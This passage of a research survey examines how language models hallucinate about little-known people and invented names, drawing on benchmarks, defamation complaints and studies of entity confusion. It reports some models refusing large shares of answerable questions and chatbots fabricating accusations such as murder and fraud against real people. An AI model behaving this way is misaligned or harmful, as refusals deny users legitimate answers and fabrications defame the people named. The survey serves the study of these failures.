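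In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models for the main co-authors of 1,596 scholars, chosen from the most and least cited quarters of ten fields and eight world regions. They checked the answers against the OpenAlex database, where a score of 1 meant that a model had found every expected co-author. DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.70 for highly cited scholars and 0.35 for less cited ones, Mixtral 8x7B averaged 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.49 and 0.32.

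The absolute scores are too high because Kalhor and Mashhadi compared only surnames and accepted fairly loose matches. OpenAlex lists about 172 co-authors per scholar, so a guessed surname has many chances to resemble a real one. When the researchers required a much closer match, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, and the relative gap between well-known and lesser-known scholars grew from twofold to more than threefold.

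The scores don't measure how often models invent answers, because Kalhor and Mashhadi removed refusals and lists that the databases didn't support at all. The unsupported lists would matter most to an obscure scholar. Even in the less cited group, everyone had more than 100 citations, well above the level at which Zhong and colleagues found almost complete failure.

### A researcher checks his own biography

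A little-known person can usually settle claims about themselves that databases and web pages cannot. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked dozens of models for his biography and counted the false statements himself. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) reports results for 33 models, 13 of which made no false statements, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The rest made between one and at least ten. Newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-4o made two false statements, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine.

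Many of the errors were close to the truth. Models dated his 2008 doctorate to 2007 or 2009, placed it at Bordeaux or Lille instead of Rennes, and credited him with software that his former students or other researchers had written. Someone who knows the field slightly would probably accept all of this. Other details, such as an interest in photography and several awards, had no basis.

Thirteen responses contained no false statements, which is encouraging, but counting false statements favors short, cautious answers. GPT-5 nano made no errors and also gave the shortest response, about an eighth as long as that of gpt-oss-20b, which made the most errors. The test covered one person and used one response per model, so it can't give a general error rate. Still, it shows that several models can avoid false statements about a little-known person, at least when that person has an uncommon name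 and a long list of publications.

### Complaints and lawsuits

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Euronews (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but the number and sex of his children and his home town were correct. ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed the town by chance. The correct town also made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who checked it would have had more reason to believe the rest.

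The privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf in March 2025, citing the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It is unclear whether the authority has ruled. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by the time of the complaint, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. If so, the change doesn't show that the model's own memory of Holmen had improved.

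In other cases, the person accused had a real connection to the crime. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped to expose a bribery scandal, and in 2023 he objected that ChatGPT had described him as one of the culprits. He threatened to sue for defamation. Willison (2024) writes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that Hood settled with OpenAI out of court, but gives no terms or source, so that outcome is uncertain. Heise also describes a journalist whom a chatbot presented as a criminal because it mixed him up with the court cases he had covered. Both men's names appeared in text about crimes that other people had committed.

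The best-known court ruling came after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and the summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a US radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the summary. Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge also considered how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have understood it.

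According to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), the court treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to meet the demanding standard of "actual malice" by showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Someone like Holmen would not normally face that standard in an American court. The case is weak evidence about rare names because Walters was fairly well known and ChatGPT was supposed to be summarising a document, not answering from memory. It also doesn't settle what would happen if a reader believed a false biography of a private person and acted on it.

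Regulators have also received complaints about less dramatic errors. Poland's data protection authority began investigating in 2023 after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented biographical details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria over a wrong date of birth.

Such cases establish that chatbots have made serious false accusations against real people, including at least one with no public profile, but they don't show how often this happens. Nobody outside the companies knows how many questions users ask about private individuals, and a false answer becomes a case only if the person learns of it and cares enough to complain. A false murder accusation is far more likely to lead to a complaint than a wrong university. Min and colleagues found no support for 84% of ChatGPT's claims about the rarest people in their sample,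 and presumably almost none of those claims led to a complaint. Errors may therefore be very common even if complaints are few, and an answer shocking enough to draw a complaint may still be extremely unusual. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to ask chatbots about many private people and count both the answers that contain accusations and those that don't.

OpenAI's remedies also do little to correct what a model has learned. When it received the complaint about the date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. In December 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of producing certain names, including Brian Hood and David Mayer. Willison notes that many of these names belonged to people who had complained about false statements, and that OpenAI's interface for programmers did not block them. The block could stop ChatGPT from accusing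 Hood again, but it left the underlying model unchanged and prevented users from asking about anyone else with the same name.

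## Questions about names that do not exist

Some researchers ask models about things that do not exist, because descriptions of little-known people are hard to check against sources. For example, there is no Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, so a grader can mark any opening date a model gives for it as wrong without a reference source.

### Why researchers invent names

Invented names also avoid disagreements between experts about the correct answer. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 contained something made up, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones. In an earlier comparison of chatbots, the three orthodontists who set the standard agreed only moderately. A nonexistent bracket system has no correct description to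 disagree about, so any detailed account of it is unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan warn that such questions are a stress test, and that the error rates don't measure how often models make things up in ordinary use.

A test of parametric memory has to give the model only the name, but some tests with invented names also supply facts about the thing named. Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, made up 3,554 organisms and spliced their names from real ones ("alpaca" and "vicuna" became "alcuna"). They listed each organism's properties in the prompt and tested whether models could reason about them.

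The name also has to stay out of a model's training data. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog posts and two fake papers about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all treating it as real. Because so little time had passed, at least some of them had probably found the papers through web search, but later models could learn the name in training. Models can also learn the names on a published list of invented ones, so the two largest tests described below come with programs that generate new names.

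### How PhantomBench works

PhantomBench, which Jung and Gonen released in June 2026, contains 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and the other 25,510 are names of events, places and creative works.

A program invents a term by replacing half of the words in a real one with words from other terms or blends of two words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The program invents the name of an event by combining a phrase that recurs in many real names, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word from the same category, such as "Wagner".

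The program then searches for each name in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. It discards any name that appears there in any of four capitalisation styles. A remaining name could still belong to something real that Dolma doesn't mention or that appeared after 2023, when the collection ends.

The remaining names go into four main types of question:

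- existence, such as "Is X a real term?"
- meaning, such as "What does X mean?"
- date, such as "When did X first emerge?"
- place, such as "Where was X discovered?"

Finally, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies each response as an abstention or not. Responses that express uncertainty, dispute the question, ask for context or suggest a similar real name count as abstentions. A plain "no" to a question about whether a name exists also counts, although it is a correct answer. On a sample of 120 responses, Gemini agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

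Jung and Gonen report the share of responses in which the model answers instead of abstaining. Questions about an invented name have no right answer, so this share is both the wrong-answer rate and the guess rate.

"False by construction" is slightly too strong for some of the terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading even if nobody has ever used the phrase. The judge should accept this reading if the model presents it as a guess, but not if the model states it as an established meaning. A date of discovery would be invented in either case.

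### Results by model and question

Jung and Gonen ran the full set on six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how often each gave a substantive answer about something that doesn't exist. The averages in the last column and some in the last row are calculated from their detailed results.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
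| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

The rates differ tenfold between models of roughly similar size. They are also twice as high for questions about meaning as for questions about existence, even without Gemma 3 12B, which raises every average.

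Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question takes the thing's existence for granted. This can't be the whole explanation, because questions about dates also take existence for granted, yet they led to fewer inventions than questions about meaning. Llama 3.1 8B even showed the opposite pattern, inventing dates for 1.4% of names but wrongly confirming that 10.0% existed. Jung and Gonen also suggest that a date or place has to be specific, while many different answers about meaning would sound plausible. This fits the results of their extra questions, where models invented more about the origin, uses and relatives of invented terms than about dates and places. A model can also put together a meaning from the words in a term, as with levamisole dermatitis, but the words give no clue to a date.

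The averages give equal weight to 17 categories of very different sizes. One source of medical terms supplied 45% of the names but counts for only a seventeenth of the average. Llama 3.1 8B explained the meaning of 25.4% of those terms as if they were real, so its average of 7.3% understates how often it would make this mistake on a typical PhantomBench term.

The other 15 models answered only smaller subsets of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly confirmed the existence of 3% of the invented terms but 29% of the invented entities. Specialist training helped in one case and hurt in two. MedGemma 4B wrongly confirmed 47.2% of the invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B wrongly confirmed 76.0% of them, compared with 66.8% for the general model Mistral 7B. The legal model SaulLM 7B wrongly confirmed 89.7% of the invented legal terms, compared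 with 63.8% for Mistral 7B.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as gpt-oss 20B, did worse than most others. At its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss 20B confirmed the existence of only 4% of the invented terms but explained the meaning of 55%. Its rates were lower at the medium setting, but Jung and Gonen counted only finished responses, and the model finished only 25% of its responses about the places of invented terms. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current leading models could have quite different rates.

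### Whether larger models invent less

Jung and Gonen compared models of different sizes on 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives the percentage of substantive answers.

| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Terms: place | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning | Entities: date | Entities: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
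| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |

Within Qwen 3, the rates of invented answers mostly fall as the models grow to 14 billion parameters, then jump at 32 billion. Averaged over the four questions about entities, the 14B model invented answers 9.9% of the time and the 32B model 27.0%, about as often as the 1.7B model. For Llama 3, the same average rose from 5.1% at 8B to 21.0% at 70B. A steady fall followed by a sudden rise looks more like a difference in later training than an effect of size, though Jung and Gonen did not test that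 explanation.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reached a more favourable view of large models. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real names, and checked them against the databases the parts came from. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to make sure none existed. Their prompts are worded as if the named thing exists, as in a request for information about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse.

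HalluLens also contains 5,000 questions about real things, generated from Wikipedia. Comparing a model's results on the two tests shows whether it declines to answer only when it should.

| Model | Treated invented name as real | Declined real question | Correct on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
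| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 24.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | 17.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |

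Bang and colleagues conclude that larger models generally do better, but their evidence is fairly weak. The largest Llama 3.1 and the larger Qwen 2.5 clearly did better than the smaller versions. The larger Mistral and Claude models did only about three points better than the smaller ones, the two Gemma models practically tied, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B model, as it did in PhantomBench. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, since Llama 3.3 70B treated far more invented names as real than Llama 3.1 70B did.

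The rate of invention also depends on the test, so no single figure gives a model's general rate. Four of these models also have results on the full PhantomBench test, and all four had much lower rates there. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 86% to 34%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 49% to 9%. The two tests rank the models in a broadly similar way, with Llama 3.1 8B lowest of the four on both and Mistral highest. PhantomBench puts the name in quotation marks, and a quarter of its questions ask whether the thing exists, which probably makes it easier for a model to decline.

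### Invented software packages

In *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan tested whether models notice that a programming request cannot be met. Some of the 270 requests were impossible in theory, such as one for a program that breaks a proven mathematical limit. Others named a plausible package, programming feature or protocol that doesn't exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry.

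The 17 models had between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters. The table shows how often they wrote code or made claims with no basis in reality.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

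Larger models were much better at noticing theoretical impossibilities, which textbooks discuss. Size helped less with invented names, and least with JavaScript and Rust packages. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote code for all 22 invented packages in those two languages. For one called dotenv-vault-lite, it gave an installation command, several examples and a security tip. Such answers can be dangerous because an attacker can register a name that models tend to accept and wait for programmers to install the package.

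The fall from 88% to 61% may also overstate the benefit of size. Dasu and colleagues ran the models up to 32B in compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so compression may account for part of the difference. They consider the trend for invented names weak, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, scored 79% at 20B and 80% at 120B. But MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, scored only 31%, so large models don't always have high rates.

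Models wrote code for a correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time, but were fooled by a misspelled real package only 14% of the time. A misspelling resembles a name the model has seen often, which gives it something to correct, while a well-formed new name contains no sign of a mistake. Edvin Munck's name likewise looks ordinary whether or not a model has learned anything about him.

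### Declining too much and declining badly

A model that declines every question gets a perfect score on invented names. In HalluLens, for example, the Gemma models refused all questions about medicines, real or not, and so never described an invented one.

Llama 3.1 8B is a less extreme case. It had the lowest average in PhantomBench, but in HalluLens it also declined 83% of questions about real things. Much of that was justified, since a model of its size can't answer most of them correctly. Mistral 7B tried 92% of the same questions and got only 17% right. Llama got about 9% right, so if it could have answered roughly as many correctly as Mistral, it declined about half of the questions it would have got right. Llama 3.1 405B did better, with a lower rate on invented names and far more correct answers to real questions.

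Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern when they added common real terms and entities. Most models declined far more often when the name was invented than when it was real, but the three that made up answers least often also declined relatively often for real names. By contrast, when Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable requests that closely resembled the impossible ones, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts.

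An abstention can also contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that the judge had counted as abstentions and found specific factual claims about related things in 23 of them. In 11 responses (17.2%), at least one claim was false. Asked about the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", for example, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that it had happened but then made up a 2017 incident in which a train derailment grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Still, a model with a low rate on PhantomBench can invent facts in its responses.

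### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen propose using invented names to study how models respond to rare ones. This would be convenient because a program can make thousands of invented names, and nobody has to research the right answers.

To test the idea, they asked eight models the same four types of question about real terms and entities. Rare ones occurred at most 15 times in Dolma and common ones at least 500 times. Counting terms and entities separately gave 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. Across these, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare names, but at only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. The models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare names. With common names, they more often implied that the thing was real but that the question didn't apply to it, for instance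 because it had no particular date.

This is good evidence that models that often decline to discuss invented names also tend to decline when names are rare. But a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. If every model declined 30 percentage points less often for rare names than for invented ones, the correlation could be just as high. The gap between 0.755 and 0.322 may also exaggerate the difference between rare and common names, because most models seldom declined for common names, and correlations tend to be low when rates vary little.

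Questions about invented names also can't measure how often a model is right about real people with rare names. A model might know a little about Edvin Munck. If it declined to answer, the user could miss a correct answer, which can't happen with an invented name.

Partial knowledge of a rare name might even make models more likely to invent facts about it. Bang and colleagues found that models made up more about invented businesses and events in moderately well-known places than in very famous or very obscure ones. They suggest that models are worst at recognizing gaps in their knowledge when that knowledge is partial. If so, tests with wholly unfamiliar names would underestimate how much models invent about slightly familiar ones. Anthropic's finding that a familiar-looking name can switch off Claude's default refusal also supports this idea.

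PhantomBench's names are also not quite like real ones. Two people rated a sample of names from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. The invented terms did not differ significantly from rare real ones, but the invented entities scored lower than real ones for both specificity (2.64 against 3.62) and plausibility (3.71 against 4.29). The difference in plausibility was not statistically significant, though the sample included only 12 real entities. Some of the names are obviously garbled, such as "Hama Battle of Fort". Odd wording could make a model more likely to decline to answer, while a vague name could make it easier to improvise, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

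PhantomBench contains no people, which is the biggest gap for questions like "Who was Edvin Munck?" Jung and Gonen left them out to protect privacy, so the correlation of 0.755 comes entirely from terms, events, places and creative works, and it could be higher or lower for people. The method would also work less well for people, because almost any ordinary first name and surname may belong to somebody, and a search of 2.3 trillion tokens can't rule out an engineer who never appeared online. Ivgi and colleagues' FakeQampari, a set of questions that call for lists of answers about made-up subjects, is more useful for studying repetition than for filling this gap.

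## Answers about someone else and answers built from typical details

A detailed answer about an invented name is bound to be wrong, but that doesn't show where the details came from. They may belong to a real person, or the model may have put them together from what is typical of painters, professors or villages. A user who looks up the details can often discover a mix-up with a namesake, but may find nothing if the model made them up.

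### Telling the two apart

A grader has to find the other entity before calling a wrong answer entity confusion. This is easy if a model credits Edvin Munck with *The Scream*. If the model calls him a Swedish composer born in 1902, the grader would have to check even composers with no web page, and still couldn't prove that no such person existed. Counts of entity confusion therefore tend to be too low, and counts of fabrication too high. Coincidental matches cause the opposite error, since some Swedish composer was probably born in 1902 whether or not the model drew on him. Several matching details, or a similar name, are better evidence of a mix-up.

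Most studies, including KGHaluBench, don't try to distinguish answers about someone else from answers built from typical details. Researchers who try usually limit the possible answers in advance. They offer the model two real candidates, choose names whose meanings they already know, or train a model on statements they wrote.

The distinction is less clear when a model borrows only part of another person's profile. Suppose it describes Munck as a Norwegian, born in 1863, who composed the opera *The Salt Road*. The nationality and birth year match Edvard Munch, but nobody composed that opera. A grader who checks each claim can record two borrowed details and one invented one, but a single label for the whole answer would be misleading.

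Li found partial borrowing on a smaller scale in answers about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. Claude Opus 4.7 listed mostly real challenge titles but assigned some of the real ones to the wrong year.

### The case of Geoffrey Ye Li

In the same study, Li asked models for the research field of each of 345 computer scientists, along with one paper, system, institution or co-author. The prompt told the models to say so if they didn't know the person. One of the researchers was Geoffrey Ye Li, who works on wireless communications. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B got his field right, but GPT-4o-mini answered that he was known for machine learning, particularly deep learning and reinforcement learning. The study presents this as a name collision in which the model confused him with machine-learning researchers around Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

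A guess at a common field explains the answer at least as well as confusion with Hinton does. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same answer when asked about Zhongzhi Luan, who works on high-performance computing and whose name is nothing like Hinton's. It named artificial intelligence, particularly machine learning, data mining and complex networks. Neither answer, as printed, includes a paper, institution or co-author, although the question asked for one. If the model had drawn on Hinton's profile, it might well have mentioned the University of Toronto.

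Machine learning is a reasonable guess for an unknown computer scientist's field, but it is always wrong in this test because the study excluded researchers who work mainly in machine learning. Li recognized that, without the request for a paper or other evidence, a model that had never encountered the researcher Dan Schatzberg could have received full credit for guessing "computer architecture".

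Two answers aren't enough to rule out some influence from the name Geoffrey. Changing the first name and asking again could help test this. If the answer for "Martin Ye Li" also described a machine-learning researcher, Hinton would probably have nothing to do with it. The original answer could be partly right, since some wireless researchers use deep learning and the study doesn't report whether Geoffrey Ye Li is one of them.

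The same data contained clearer name collisions. An audit found that 59 of the 345 researchers shared their exact name with a different researcher who had at least 100 citations. A model that describes the other researcher has not invented anything, and the question contains little information about which one is meant. Li removed these questions from the final results. An earlier check found mistaken identities in 16 of the reference profiles themselves. For these, the bibliographic database had supplied a researcher from another field, such as chemistry or virology, and no computer scientist of that name existed.

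Models from different companies rarely give identical wrong answers about rare facts, which suggests that most errors don't come from confusion with a famous namesake. Such confusion should often lead different models to the same mistake. Among the rare facts that both models in a pair got wrong, Li found no identical wrong answers for typical pairs and an average of 2% across pairs. The comparison would miss two answers that described the same wrong person in different words.

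### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can also give the wrong answer because a common statement resembles a rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" appears with his name so often that it influenced the answer more than "singer" did.

Their definition uses two groups of true statements in the training text. The statements share some words, but each group also has words of its own and leads to a different answer. Overshadowing occurs when a model sees the words of the rarer statement and gives the answer that belongs to the more popular one. Zhang and colleagues measure it with a relative error rate:

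R = how often the rare question gets the popular answer ÷ how often the popular question gets the popular answer.

They then define two ratios:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of popular statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the shared words plus the rare statement's own words, divided by the length of its own words. In the North Korean example, six shared words and one distinguishing word ("singer") give L = 7.

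To control these ratios exactly, the team trained models on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. With S for model size, the results followed three relations:

R = α log(P ÷ Pc)

R = β log(L ÷ Lc)

R = γ log(S ÷ Sc)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Each relation holds the other two quantities fixed, so the three don't combine into one formula. Because the relations are logarithmic, multiplying P by ten adds the same amount to R whether P rises from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100.

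Suppose, for example, that the training text contains 100 statements that the painter Munck was born in Oslo and 10 that the engineer Munck was born in Aarhus, so P is 10. With the made-up constants α = 0.2 and Pc = 1, and logarithms to base 10, R = 0.2 × log(10) = 0.2. If the model answers "Oslo" for the painter 90% of the time, it will wrongly answer "Oslo" for the engineer 0.2 × 90% = 18% of the time. With 1,000 statements about the painter, P is 100, R doubles to 0.4 and the wrong answer appears 36% of the time, even though the number of statements about the engineer hasn't changed.

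Length has a similar effect. "The engineer Munck was born in" has five shared words and one distinguishing word, so L is 6. If the rare statements instead read "The Danish railway bridge engineer Munck was born in", four of the nine words are distinguishing, so L falls to 2.25 and the law predicts fewer mix-ups.

The relation with size is more surprising, since it predicts that larger models make *more* of these errors. They don't necessarily make more errors overall, because R counts only the cases where the popular answer replaces the rare one, and a larger model could give fewer wrong answers of other kinds.

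Zhang and colleagues also used the relations fitted on artificial sentences to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks, such as saying where an event took place. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, so for an actual rate of 50%, the prediction might have been 46% or 54%. However, these tasks also used artificial facts whose frequencies the team controlled. For real training text, they report only that more frequent knowledge tends to overshadow less frequent knowledge in the model OLMo, and they say that measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely remains an open problem.

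The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. Zhang and colleagues derive a mathematical bound showing that a model should generalise better from popular statements as P and L grow, and suggest that the model then applies those statements too widely. But the bound covers only popular statements, so it doesn't prove that the model does worse on rare ones.

Their method for reducing the errors gives some further support. It hides a word in the prompt, such as "African" in a question about a famous African machine-learning researcher, and measures how much the model's predictions change. It then favours answers that depend on the hidden word. On one set of questions about times, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 39.5% to 61.2%. So the model must often have given the right answer some probability even when it ranked a wrong answer higher.

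Overshadowing can produce both answers about someone else and answers built from typical details. The chatbot DeepSeek wrongly named Kaplan as an author of a lesser-known paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, when he had co-written a more famous paper on scaling laws. GPT-4's answer about the novel *Choke* fits the same pattern. The shared words can also be as general as "computer science" and "research subfield". If the person's name has too little influence, the most likely answer is a field common among computer scientists. Overshadowing could therefore explain the answer about Geoffrey Ye Li even if the model did not confuse him with Hinton.

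### Names with several meanings

Two studies from 2024 tested language models on names that belong to more than one thing. Those models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, chose 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They first checked that six models could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, as in "Provide the founding year for Apple", and scored whether the model chose the right meaning, ignoring whether the year was correct.

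The models chose the correct meaning of a name 80.0% of the time, and 90.5% when the prompt also gave the type, as in "company Apple". Without the type, they were right 85.4% of the time when the question required the meaning they preferred and 74.5% when it required the other. They tended to prefer the more popular meaning. The Wikipedia page for Boeing the company is almost 1.5 times as popular as the page for its founder, and no model chose the founder when asked for Boeing's date of birth. Models did better with Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular than the company.

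All of these names are well known, and the models had shown they could describe both meanings. A person with a rare name is worse off, because a model may know only the famous namesake.

*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduces WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name. Each prompt includes documents about the namesakes, so WhoQA tests reading rather than recall from training. One question is about George Washington's occupation, and its documents describe a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. An answer counts as correct only if it covers every namesake.

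In WhoQA, all 11 models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given one document at a time. When they were given all the documents together, with no warning that the answers would differ, accuracy ranged from 9.9% for Qwen1.5 14B to 83.8% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 36.0%. Some of these failures were harmless, since GPT-3.5 often pointed out that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B often chose one person and ignored the rest. Models that overlook namesakes in the documents they are given probably also overlook them when answering from memory, but WhoQA doesn't test that.

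### When the wrong candidate is more famous

A newer test found that models in doubt don't simply pick the more famous candidate, at least when the prompt names both. The results for Boeing and Tesla had suggested that they do. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) created the test, Scientist QA, which has 2,925 questions. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. They illustrate this with a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and the options Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Almost every error is a case of entity confusion, because the only wrong option is the other scientist.

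The team also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. The last column shows how many of the wrong choices came from models that had answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 58% |
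| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45% |

Many mix-ups therefore happened even though the model could state the relevant facts separately. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the error rate was zero in six of the eight settings and never above 3.4%. Gemini's low rates are hard to compare with other models' because Gemini helped write the questions.

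Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model, at every setting tested, had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at the high setting had an error rate of 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. For Claude at the low setting, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%. Errors were also less common when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame.

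Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from particular associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, rather than from a general preference for famous people. Famous scientists are probably also easier to rule out, because models have learned more about them. A model trained on a great deal of text about Einstein will probably recall that he formulated special relativity, but it may not have learned the fact that excludes an obscure candidate.

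This result doesn't refute the law of overshadowing, which concerns how often competing *statements* appear, not how famous people are. Hu and colleagues could not measure those frequencies because the models' training text is not public. The result also doesn't show that fame is irrelevant when two people share a name, since Scientist QA always gives two different names. A question about Edvin Munck, by contrast, doesn't ask the model to choose between him and Edvard Munch. The results may not carry over to much more obscure people, because the questions use only scientists with Wikipedia profiles.

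### Stock names and stock lists

Scientist QA does not cover open-ended fabrication, where a model invents an answer without candidates to choose from. These invented answers often vary less than one might expect, because models reuse the same material.

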